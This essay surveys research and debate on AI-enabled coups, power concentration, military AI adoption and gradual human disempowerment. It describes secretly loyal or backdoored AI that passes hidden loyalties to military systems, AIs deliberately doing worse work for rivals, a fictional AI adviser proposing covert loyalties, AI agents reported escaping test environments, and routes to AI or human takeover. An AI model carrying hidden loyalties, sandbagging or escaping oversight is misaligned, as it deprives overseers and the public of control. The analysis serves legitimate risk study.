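- **Exclusive access:** a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else.

Forethought calculates that if AIs use computing power as efficiently as the human brain by 2030, a company could run a workforce of 1 to 10 billion copies. An AI can work all 8,760 hours of the year, about five times as many as a person does, so these copies could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Nobody knows whether AI will be that efficient by then, but a plotter could manage with far fewer copies, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

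A leader can acquire a loyal workforce without planning a coup. In one of the boxed stories, a company trains AI engineers to follow any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits as well, but managers argue these would hurt productivity. In another, an army in a hurry buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies what they should do when the two conflict. Davidson thinks it might be entirely legal in the United States today to program such robots to follow the president's orders.

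These stories are believable because the leaders have an ordinary reason to want obedient staff, and some right to expect obedience. It is hard to write instructions that make an AI do what a legitimate president wants but stop at the right moment. During a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president may disagree about what is legal, and the AI would have to choose between them.

Seva Gunitsky, who studies autocracies, doubts that AI can free rulers from depending on people. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises an article written with Bruce Schneier for Foreign Affairs. Dictators have usually had to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, and AI seems to offer both. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would run half of the federal government's operations within two years. But engineers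 have to maintain and retrain these systems. The ruler can't judge their work, and they can decide which threats he is shown and how late.

There is some evidence that governments already see such people as hard to replace. When IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, the Kremlin offered them subsidised mortgages and exemptions from military service. Most autocracies can't build the best AI themselves, so their engineers may be foreigners who answer to another government. In June 2026 an American order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut the models off for every customer until the end of the month.

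This objection is strong against a dictator who rents his AI but weaker against the head of an AI company, who controls the supply. It also depends on AI needing human engineers for the foreseeable future, whereas Forethought is considering AI that could do their jobs. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so the number of people whose help a plotter needs could shrink for years before it reaches zero. Until then, a handful of engineers might be able to stop a coup by refusing to work on it, so safeguards for people who refuse would be very valuable.

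Forethought worries most about secret loyalties when the person behind them leads an AI company. Once the company's internal AIs are loyal to that person, they can pass the loyalty on to the systems they help develop, including ones the company later sells to an army. The army's own checks may then come too late. The report says that doing this unnoticed with a prominent model would have been very difficult in 2025, because the deception was crude and took a lot of human work. With automated research, it would need fewer people. Whether auditors could still find the loyalty depends on how much they can see and how good their tools are.

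Exclusive access can arise in two ways. The number of leading companies may fall, because training costs are rising or because a government merges their projects. Access within each company may also narrow to a few executives. A company has good reason to restrict a model with dangerous abilities to a small group, but its chief executive can demand an exemption. Automation also removes the need to share the model with hundreds of researchers.

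By April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever come top on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and Forethought expected the number of leading projects to fall further. Twenty months later, the same three companies have the strongest public models, so this part of the forecast hasn't come true so far. However, we can learn little from public models about who has access inside each company.

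### From risk factors to routes

Forethought describes four routes that use military AI, alongside conventional coups and the gradual removal of checks by a leader already in office.

| Route | Main risk factor | What the plotter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Order the army's AIs to seize power | Loyal workforce | An automated army that obeys one person |
| Activate a hidden loyalty in the army's AIs | Secret loyalty | An automated army that bought compromised AIs |
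| Hack the army's AIs | Exclusive access | An automated army and far better hacking than the defenders have |
| Build a new armed force quickly | Exclusive access | Superhuman weapons research and the means to manufacture the weapons |
| Stage a conventional coup | Exclusive access | Human supporters, with AI helping on strategy and propaganda |
| Remove the checks on an elected leader | Loyal workforce and exclusive access | Control of the executive branch |

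The first three routes only work if armed forces have already replaced many soldiers with machines, which militaries may be slow to do. Building a new force doesn't require this, but factories take time to build and are hard to hide. An elected leader needs neither robots nor a secret factory. He can use AI to watch opponents, find weaknesses in the constitution and replace officials who object, and his office gives him a legal reason to do much of this. Davidson thinks military coups are very rare in mature democracies but that executive coups are a real danger even without AI. The elected leader's route, the last in the table, is therefore the easiest to imagine starting soon.

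The risk factors also reinforce one another. A company head with openly obedient AI engineers can use them to create secretly loyal products. A president with exclusive access to a superhuman AI adviser can ask it how to get loyal AIs into the army, and whether the ones already there are loyal enough to support a coup. Secretly loyal AIs can add to their master's advantage by doing worse work for everyone else.

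The report illustrates this with the fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralised American AI project in 2030. Reeves replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The army deploys these systems. When the President tries to escalate a conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

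The story makes the interactions easy to remember, but it gives most of the difficult steps only a sentence each. No outside organisation can find the hidden loyalty, and the generals "watch helplessly" because they can't override the robots. On Singh's theory, the outcome would also depend on any remaining human troops and on whether they knew that the others still supported the government. A reader who doubts the last scene would find little to check in the story alone, but can go back to the analysis and ask how much of the army Reeves would have needed to control.

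### Matching safeguards to routes

Forethought recommends countering openly loyal AI workforces by training AIs to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. It also recommends that government AI not serve partisan interests, and that no one person direct enough military AIs to stage a coup. That limit would have to be low if a tenth of the force could be enough for a coup. It would also be hard to apply in the United States, where the president commands all the armed forces. Congress might therefore have to require a second official's approval before AIs could use force inside the country.

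To counter secret loyalties, the report recommends auditing models, their training data and their training code, and setting up security that even senior executives can't get around. Armies should also buy from several suppliers. Suppose three companies each supply a third of an army's AIs, and one company's AIs are secretly loyal to its chief executive. He would control a third of the force, far more than the tenth in Davidson's example. Buying from several suppliers would protect the country only if the other two thirds actively resisted, so the policy also requires clear instructions about what to do in a coup.

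The answer to exclusive access is to share capabilities with several independent groups and tell them how companies are using their computing power. Legislatures would need their own technical experts. Forethought also advises governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks. Sharing is risky because a model that can find flaws in a rival's software can also help criminals. Limiting access to courts, legislators and approved auditors would reduce this risk, but someone would have to decide which auditors to approve.

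The paper acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to a coup, but argues that a company head can't cancel government oversight alone, and that leaders may not think seriously about seizing power until an opportunity appears. The safeguards might therefore stop Kastner's company head, who starts out wanting only to keep his options open. The argument is less reassuring about a head of government, who can appoint the overseers.

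### About 23%, on two conditions

Probabilities help show which routes deserve the most attention. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026 by a writer who goes by nonplus, gives one for each route. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, with wide ranges. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AIs reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

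Most of this risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders come to only about 8%. The main obstacle on these routes is the company's own government, which could notice the threat and is strong enough to intervene.

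That is a sensible reason to worry less about a company head acting alone, as long as the government sees what is happening. It doesn't apply when the head of government is the company's partner, because the head of government would supply the legal authority and the army that the company lacks, and the company would supply the AI.

The route through an autocracy hardly resembles a coup, because an autocracy's rulers already control their country and might never need to persuade an officer to change sides. Most of the safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups* are designed for democracies, and an honest audit of every American company would not stop a foreign government that was ahead in AI. Someone who thought only about coups could miss one of the largest routes on nonplus's list.

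To get from 23% to an overall probability, a reader has to supply the chances of the two conditions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives this century, and a 50% chance that developers solve alignment if it does:

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.23 = 0.092, or about 9%.

Those two chances are only illustrations. Putting them at 60% and 20% gives a result slightly under 3%, while 90% and 80% gives about 17%. Two people could therefore agree completely about politics and still give estimates that differ by a factor of six.

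The total chance of rule by a tiny group is at least 9% and may be higher, because the 9% leaves out futures in which people seize power with AI that falls short of superintelligence, or with AIs that later turn on them.

### Why the published numbers don't line up

Nonplus's 8% for company leaders falls within the AI Futures Project's range of 2% to 20%, but this isn't evidence that they agree, because the two estimates are conditional on different things. The AI Futures Project assumes only that no AI takeover happens, so its estimate also covers futures where nobody builds superintelligence. The same beliefs can therefore produce different figures under the two conditions.

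We can see this with the same illustrative chances if we assume, for simplicity, that unaligned superintelligence always leads to AI takeover and that no company head can take power without superintelligence.

1. Aligned superintelligence arrives in 40% of futures (0.80 × 0.50).
2. A company leader takes control in 8% of those, or 3.2% of all futures.
3. No AI takeover happens in 60% of futures: the 40% with aligned superintelligence and the 20% with none.
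4. Given no AI takeover, the chance that a company leader takes control is 3.2 ÷ 60, or about 5%.

So one person could honestly report 8%, 5% or 3%, depending on the condition.

The estimates also count different events. The AI Futures Project's figure is for one company head who becomes dictator, while nonplus counts any group smaller than 25. That would include the ten to twenty members of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* if the committee kept control. A ruling party's inner circle of 200 would be too large for nonplus's definition. It could still meet Stead and Hobbs's, which sets no maximum size but requires that most people lose power irreversibly. *AI-Enabled Coups* mainly concerns control of a country, which is much easier to achieve than control of humanity's future.

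Seizing power in one country could be a step towards seizing it worldwide, though. In *AI-enabled coups*, a shorter post about their report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in whichever country leads on superhuman AI. To compare an estimate about countries with one about the world, we would need to know how often a national takeover leads to a global one, and there is no historical record of this.

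### What a model built on guesses can do

Nonplus's estimates mix overall gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. The calculation can't add information about the world that the inputs lack. It is only mildly reassuring if the overall guess and the model roughly agree, because the same person supplied both.

Small differences in the inputs can also change the result a lot, as they did with Kastner's four assumptions. Few people can feel the difference between 60% and 70% confidence, but that difference compounds when a route has several steps.

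Splitting the risk into many routes can also inflate the total. An author might give 2% to a route that should get 0.1%, because 0.1% feels overconfident. Ten such estimates each look modest but add up to 20%, when the total should be 1%.

Adding up the probabilities of routes also requires a rule for counting futures that combine several of them. Hadshar, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, told 80,000 Hours that she expects the routes to work together. In Kastner's story, for example, a company head ends up ruling from behind a president. An analyst could count this under company leaders or under an alliance between a company and a head of government, but counting it under both would inflate the total. Which one the analyst chooses doesn't affect the total, but it does change the 8%, so the split between companies and governments depends partly on how mixed cases are classified.

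The method still has advantages over a single story. It forces an author to give consistent probabilities, and it helps people find out where they disagree. A reader who is confident that the democracies will stay ahead can lower the probability of the route through an autocracy and leave the others alone. Two people who both put the total risk at about 20% may discover that one is worried almost entirely about Beijing and the other about San Francisco. The reasons given for the probabilities are probably more useful than the probabilities themselves. Nonplus also lists the questions whose answers would most change the estimates, which gives researchers something to work on.

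We also can't tell directly from the probabilities which policy is best. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively favours a government-led project over a private one if the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government. Its reasons are that companies have no experience of governing political power, and that a private AGI might answer to a chief executive who could outwit or ignore the board. This seems at first to conflict with nonplus's finding that most of the risk involves heads of government, and with the advice in *AI-Enabled Coups* to avoid centralising AI.

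The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Nonplus estimates how often each route would succeed in the world we are likely to get. Someone choosing between a public and a private project needs to know how the risk would change under each. A government project with strong courts and an informed legislature might be safer than a private one, even if governments account for most of the danger overall. But the 23% is no reason to assume that moving AI from a company to a government would make a coup less likely, and a president who wanted to stay in office could use that claim to justify the move.

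### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

Davidson and his co-authors consider AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. In an earlier post, Davidson argued that human takeover might be the worse of the two. He points out that people often fall far short of their own moral standards, and that evolution selected for selfishness and cruelty because they frequently benefited our ancestors. Developers can instead train an AI to be kind and honest, watch how it behaves and correct it.

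The comparison is harder when limited to those who take over. A person who seizes the world is unlikely to be typical, and may be unusually ruthless or vindictive. An AI that seizes the world against human wishes isn't typical either, since its training must have failed in some important way. Its friendliness in ordinary conversation might be very weak evidence of its goals. Davidson's argument is strongest if alignment tends to fail slightly, leaving an AI that is power-hungry but still has many decent values. If alignment tends to fail completely, the AI might pursue goals that are worthless to us and have no reason to keep anyone alive.

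A human dictator would probably want some people around. That isn't always good for them, because a ruler can want enemies to suffer, whereas an AI with alien goals might be indifferent to them. But survivors or their descendants would have some chance of a better ruler later. That chance would be small if the dictator used AI to preserve his rule indefinitely, which Forethought thinks is possible.

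Others question whether the comparison is worth making. *New 80k problem profile*, a post accompanying an 80,000 Hours article on power concentration, mentions two complaints. The first is that most takeovers would involve both people and AIs seeking power, so the distinction would look unclear at the time. The second is that most of the future's value would be lost either way, even if it became clear who was in charge.

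The first complaint is convincing for anyone trying to stop a takeover in progress, who would have to treat an ambitious executive and his possibly disloyal AI as one problem. The second is less convincing, because it assumes that all human rulers are about equally bad. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* says that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems among the people who shape the future. It adds that a variety of values makes moral trade possible, in which each side gives up what it cares about less in exchange for what it cares about more. Twenty rulers who disagree could make such trades and a single dictator could not, but nonplus's estimate counts both cases as fewer than 25 people.

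The comparison also affects how much alignment research is worth, because better alignment makes AI takeover less likely but human takeover more likely. Under the illustrative assumptions above, raising the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 80% would cut the chance of AI takeover from 40% to 16%, but raise the chance of fewer than 25 people controlling aligned superintelligence from about 9% to about 15%. This would be a net benefit unless human takeover is more than four times as bad as AI takeover. If safeguards against coups also halved the 23%, the chance of control by such a small group would instead fall to about 7%.

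## The case that a sudden seizure of power is improbable

Nonplus's 23% includes a guess at the chance that a plotter could get hold of enough force. Jake Steckler, an AI policy researcher and former US Army aviation officer, thinks people who worry about AI put that chance far too high. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026), he agrees that recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, hacked companies and probed government websites are a serious concern, but he doubts that they are the first steps towards an AI overthrowing governments by force.

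Steckler writes about AI acting for itself, and he sees three ways it could gain the force it needs:

- It takes over existing weapons. In the usual version, these are drones and other systems that an army has built and then handed over to AI.
- It builds its own weapons, in autonomous factories, in automated factories it has captured, or by persuading enough people to do the work.
- It gets armed forces not to fight. It might threaten or persuade leaders until they order their troops to stand down, or control something so dangerous, such as America's nuclear arsenal, that nobody dares resist.

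The AI would also have to want power, and people would have to be careless enough to let it get that far. Steckler concedes that no single obstacle is impossible to overcome. He argues that a takeover would have to overcome all of them, and that this would take a long time, during which people would become more alert to the danger.

### Helicopters without an internet connection

The United States has over 2 million troops, roughly 750 bases abroad, thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, and hundreds of warships. People operate this equipment, and the armed forces generally keep it locked up and off the internet. Steckler, one of hundreds of company commanders, was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

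That seems right about the helicopters themselves, but an army also needs spare parts, fuel and schedules. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that armed forces will use AI agents for logistics and maintenance within a few years. An AI in charge of maintenance might keep many helicopters on the ground, but it still couldn't fly them. It could weaken an army this way but not acquire one.

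Today's "AI-enabled" drones don't change this much. Most still need a pilot, and somebody has to switch on the small ones by hand and load the larger ones onto a catapult. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a longer study for the Carnegie Endowment, gives more detail. Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting, although it had more autonomous technology than before.

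An AI that waited for armies to replace their crews with machines could wait a long time, because armies replace things slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made horse cavalry obsolete. The Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. The Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025.

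Better engineering removes only some of the delay in deploying new military hardware. The Navy ordered an unmanned helicopter, the MQ-8C Fire Scout, in 2012, and it first flew a year later. The Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019, after six years of development and testing. Even if a superintelligence had designed the helicopter in an afternoon, it might still have had to wait for many of the tests.

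An AI would also have trouble manufacturing its own arsenal. Chinese drones make up 90% of the American commercial market, and American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. One manufacturer told CNN that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive", because American weapons can't use Chinese components. Firms that build unmanned ships compete with data centres for the same engines. An AI would have to buy parts in these markets without raising suspicion.

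The Carnegie study also includes cases that went quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for an attack drone copied from an Iranian design. The drone was in combat less than a year later. Ukraine cut its approval time for new drones from between one and two years to as little as two weeks. Steckler concludes that a total war would lower most but not all of the barriers. The scenarios often assume a race with China that feels nearly as urgent as a war, so peacetime delays are a poor guide to how long the same steps would take in them.

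### What the Pentagon did with AI in 2025 and 2026

In the war with Iran, AI made a large difference to one task, choosing targets. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a War on the Rocks article, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) describe AI as now central to American warfighting. American forces used Claude through Maven, Palantir's targeting system. According to an official Steckler cites, image recognition had already raised the number of targets Maven could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

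American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. At its top speed, Maven could have processed all of them in less than three days, so finding targets was probably not what limited the campaign. The faster targeting did not win the war either, and Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, counts the campaign as another failure of strategic air power. This supports the sceptics, because making one task fifty times faster left the overall result much as it might have been without AI.

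Attempts to buy autonomous weapons went worse. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, attack drones that cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine, where comparable drones cost less than $1,000.

Office software spread much faster. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon launched its own platform for AI models 54 days after the order to build it. About six months later, the platform had 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of the defence workforce, and they had created 100,000 custom agents. But user numbers don't measure how much work has changed, and Canter (2026) writes in *Automating the Action Officer* that if a revolution in white-collar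 automation is coming, "you wouldn't know it at the Pentagon".

The sceptics' case is therefore stronger for robots than for software. Cotra worries that armed forces might come to depend on one company's AI, and that dependence could begin in planning and logistics long before anyone automates a tank. Kane and Chaudhry warn that AI may stay confined to a few early-adopter offices unless the Pentagon builds up its staff and infrastructure. Even such limited adoption might be enough for a plotter if it included the right offices.

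Oversight has also lagged. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office given the job of overseeing the Pentagon's responsible use of AI in 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Slow adoption is reassuring partly because it gives overseers time to catch up, but an office with three people may not manage that.

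### How firmly people stay in the decisions

American policy requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler calls the wording loose by design. At five thousand targets a day, 100 officers on duty at all times would each have just under half an hour per target. Five officers would each have less than a minute and a half, which leaves very little time for judgement even though a human is still part of each decision.

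Soldiers' caution may be a stronger safeguard than the policy. During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, treats building trust in such technology as a separate problem from buying it. Daniels also expects most future operations to take place where connections are poor or absent. That makes it harder to run a large AI model from a distant data centre, but it also gives armies a reason to want weapons that can make decisions without a connection.

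Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, armed forces don't necessarily want to take people out of decisions, but competition could push them to do it. Nuclear weapons may be an exception. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that their use will always come down to political decisions. Even if that is correct, it only rules out an AI making the decision, and a president who had seized power would still have the weapons.

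### Why organisations may set the pace

Steckler's argument about armies is a special case of a broader view. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable AI and its effects. Many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics take only the first seriously. People who want to protect existing institutions often take only the second seriously. Few people work in the "missing quadrant", which takes both seriously.

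Kapoor and his co-authors expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Two of them had argued something similar in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. Their view therefore allows for powerful AI with large effects.

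People plotting a sudden coup would have to turn a lead in AI into control of a country before their rivals catch up or the government reacts. If each institution takes years to change how it works, a lead of a few months may be of little use.

Kapoor and colleagues are also less convinced that an intelligence explosion is close. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. A result like this could go out of date within months, and they plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

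Their argument is about society as a whole, but a conspiracy requires rapid change in only a few organisations. AI companies are the most likely to change quickly, since they already use AI for much of their own work.

Kapoor and his co-authors also complain that people tend to stop thinking once they have found a bottleneck. For example, people point out that clinical trials, not drug discovery, limit how fast AI can cure diseases, but don't ask whether trials could be made faster. Anyone assessing the risk of a coup should likewise ask who could remove each obstacle. The head of state could remove several of the military ones.

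### When the plotter already commands the army

Most of Steckler's obstacles look different for a head of state with legal command of the armed forces.

| Obstacle | An AI acting for itself | A head of state |
|---|---|---|
| People operate the equipment | Serious, because it has no crews | Crews already take his orders, but may refuse illegal ones |
| Equipment is locked up and offline | Serious | Slight, because his officers hold the keys |
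| Armed forces replace old systems slowly | Serious | Smaller, because he may need only a few units |
| Factories and parts take time | Serious | Serious for a robot army, smaller for a few hundred drones |
| New weapons need testing | Serious | Smaller, because his appointees run the tests |
| A person must approve the use of force | Serious while the rule holds | Slight, because he can choose the person |

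An executive can weaken weapons testing without new laws. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80% through a memorandum. Critics worried that weapons would fail in combat, and there is no sign that anyone was planning a coup. But a president could use the same power to prevent close scrutiny of whom new drones obeyed.

Steckler's third way of gaining force also becomes much easier for a commander-in-chief, who can order troops to stand down. An AI has to threaten or trick somebody into giving that order.

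Steckler notes that leaders can order new weapons into service through the chain of command but can't make units use them well. For about a decade, the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones that were poorly suited to them, and some units left the drones behind when they deployed. Officers might also leave behind robots that a president bought for a coup.

A coup, however, might need only a few battalions, as Forethought notes. Three battalions of 800 soldiers would be about one in 830 of America's troops, so the speed at which the whole military changes is weak evidence of whether a president could automate a force of that size. Replicator's few hundred drones were too few for a war with China, but that many might be plenty in one capital against people who weren't expecting them.

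A president whose weapons still need human crews faces a remaining obstacle. Singh's theory applies to these crews, so he must convince them that he is winning. An elected leader who enlarges his powers gradually may never have to convince soldiers of this. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers might refuse, and that governments may be able to identify and destroy dissenters easily. Slow automation therefore protects against a head of state too, but mainly by keeping people in the army who can refuse orders.

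The head of an AI company is closer to the AI's position than to the president's, because he has no legal command and no crews. He would need either a partner in government or army software that was secretly loyal to him. The military evidence is another reason to agree with nonplus that heads of government account for most of the risk.

Steckler's case is strongest for the next several years because many of these obstacles are delays, which count heavily against a scenario set in 2028 but much less against one set in 2045.

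### Ten steps at 80% each

Steckler says the "compounding unlikelihood" of so many events makes the worst outcomes improbable by default. If a plot needs ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

If a scenario requires ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%. At 70% per step, it is about 3%. Marcus makes a similar complaint without numbers in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He finds each later passage of the story less likely than the last, and he objects that the story contains no serious analysis of alternatives.

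One reply is that the steps aren't independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the plotters' AI is far better than anyone else's. If it is, each step has a 98% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 62% chance. Averaged over the two cases, every step still has an 80% chance, but the chance that all ten succeed is now

0.5 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 0.41.

Something like this is plausible for coups, since the risk factors that Forethought identifies reinforce one another.

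This reply works against a sceptic who judged each step separately and then multiplied, but not against one who estimated the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct however closely the steps are connected, so a sceptic who honestly estimates 80% for each of ten steps can conclude that the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. The argument then has to be about whether 80% is too low for the later steps. Believers in the scenario can also misjudge its probability, since psychologists have found that people often rate a detailed story as likelier than the probabilities of its parts allow.

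Another reply is that a capable planner adapts. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success. If every failed step could be retried once with the same odds, each step would succeed 96% of the time, and all ten would succeed about 66% of the time. But a failed attempt to corrupt an army's software may get the plotters arrested. If half of all failures exposed the plot, each step would succeed 88% of the time, and the chance that all ten succeed would drop to about 28%. How much adapting helps therefore depends heavily on how often the plotters can fail without being discovered.

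In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) put great weight on capability, expecting superintelligence to surpass people in military as well as scientific and economic matters. They point out that within a year AI went from never beating the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the strongest. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, rejects the comparison with board games. He argues that you can be sure a much better chess player will win even if you don't know how, but that in the physical world moving enough material around the globe takes a long time, and somebody may notice the preparations.

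Chess partly supports both views. The best player in the world will lose with only a king against a king and queen, because skill can't make up for having almost no pieces. A rogue AI starts with very few resources, while a president starts with most of them. Kaveh also writes about human extinction, which requires far more than a coup does, including building a machine civilisation.

A plotter whose first plan failed could try a different one. This is a good answer to Marcus, who criticises the particular course of events in *AI 2027*, but a weaker answer to Steckler, because almost any violent plan would face some of the obstacles he describes, such as needing weapons or people willing to use them.

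The last reply is that a small group could take power by several routes. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A sceptic who shows that one route has only a 10% chance therefore hasn't shown that the total risk is 10%.

But routes can also depend on one another. Suppose all three need the plotters to have a commanding lead in AI, which has a 20% chance, and each then has an independent 50% chance of working. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5³), or 17.5%. Someone who argues that each route is likelier because its steps are connected can't then treat the routes as unconnected when adding them up. This reply is also weaker against Steckler, who considers three ways to gain force and argues that each would be hard.

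No one has measured any of these probabilities, so neither 11% nor 27% is an estimate of the real risk. The calculations still help identify what a sceptic and a worrier disagree about. The two might accept the same chance for every route and differ only over how many routes need a commanding lead.

### Whether dramatic stories lose the officials

Steckler also thinks dramatic takeover scenarios do harm, because he expects policymakers and national security professionals to dismiss them. He would rather talk to these groups about dangers they already recognise, such as poorly controlled AI in weapons. He says many of the remedies for those dangers would also help against the more extreme ones, so advocates would lose little by starting with the familiar dangers.

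Others are harsher. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, calls science-fiction scenarios "primarily a vessel for fear" and thinks they don't lead to realistic changes in policy. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that the technology industry is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real danger that flared up between two nuclear powers.

Some evidence suggests that defence experts are less dismissive of these scenarios than Steckler fears. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* is critical of them, but it says *AI 2027* captures fears widely shared among defence intellectuals. Ben Zweibelson, who has spent more than three decades in the defence community, argues that conventional military frameworks can't contain artificial general intelligence. Neither source is a survey of officials, so it remains unclear how many officials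 dismiss the scenarios.

Even if most officials did dismiss the scenarios, that would be a reason to present the risk differently, not to think it smaller. Coups by heads of state are easier to present than robot uprisings, since any official who has followed Venezuela has seen an elected leader dismantle the checks on his power. But they may be awkward to discuss with an official who works for a leader who might attempt one.

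Steckler's advice to start with familiar dangers also works better for rogue AI than for coups. Requiring a person to approve every strike helps against a faulty drone and against an AI with its own plans, but it helps little if that person is loyal to a president who wants to use the drones on his opponents. An official who had prepared only for malfunctions would have no reason to require a second approval from someone the president doesn't control.

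## The case that control would be lost gradually

Steckler's locked hangars and human pilots would hinder only someone who tried to take power by force. People could also lose control of a country without any use of force, if AI did so much of the work of running the country that their wishes stopped mattering. Researchers who worry about this gradual disempowerment think that stories with a plot and a villain miss the more likely danger. The idea reached mainstream news in October 2026, when CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* under a headline calling it possibly the hardest to stop.

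### How people stop being needed

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the main statement of the idea, argues that states, economies and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people to function. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need staff, and customs that ruin the people who follow them tend to die out. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, this dependence weakens and people lose bargaining power.

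David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours in January 2026 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth.

Competition is enough to cause this, even if the AIs never disobey anyone. If machines become safer surgeons than people, a hospital that lets a human operate is risking patients' lives, even if its managers prefer human surgeons. Duvenaud accepts the economists' point that there will always be useful work for people at some wage. But he thinks employing them may still be more trouble than it's worth, much as few businesses would want 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour.

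The argument about culture is less familiar. Cultures that harm their own members tend to die out. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex and no longer exists. This selection is already weaker in a rich world with one global culture. AIs will also produce more of what people read and watch, and an idea that harms people could spread among AIs without harming the AIs.

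### From wages to AI profits

Taxation shows how a loss in one part of society can speed up losses in the others:

1. AI does more of the work, so wages shrink and AI companies' profits grow.
2. The government taxes those profits to replace the income tax it has lost.
3. It now depends less on having healthy, educated workers and more on keeping AI companies happy.
4. Schools and universities look like a poor investment, so fewer people learn enough to question what the AIs recommend.
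5. Most people live on payments from the state and spend their free time campaigning for larger ones. Officials come to see them as a nuisance and look for ways to limit their influence.
6. With less political influence, people find it harder to change the tax system or to control the AIs that shape public opinion.

Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 it collects from taxes on people's work and $10 from AI companies. If bad schools and clinics reduce earnings by a tenth, the government loses $8. If a tenth of the AI industry moves abroad, it loses $1. If the two sources of revenue were swapped, the same neglect of schools and clinics would cost $1, and losing a tenth of the AI industry would cost $8. The finance ministry's advice could then change completely, even if its officials cared about people as much as before.

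The third step is the most open to doubt, and the closest evidence comes from countries that depend on oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't need them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, but their situation is still worrying because it shows that a state can make its citizens comfortable while giving them very little say in how they are governed.

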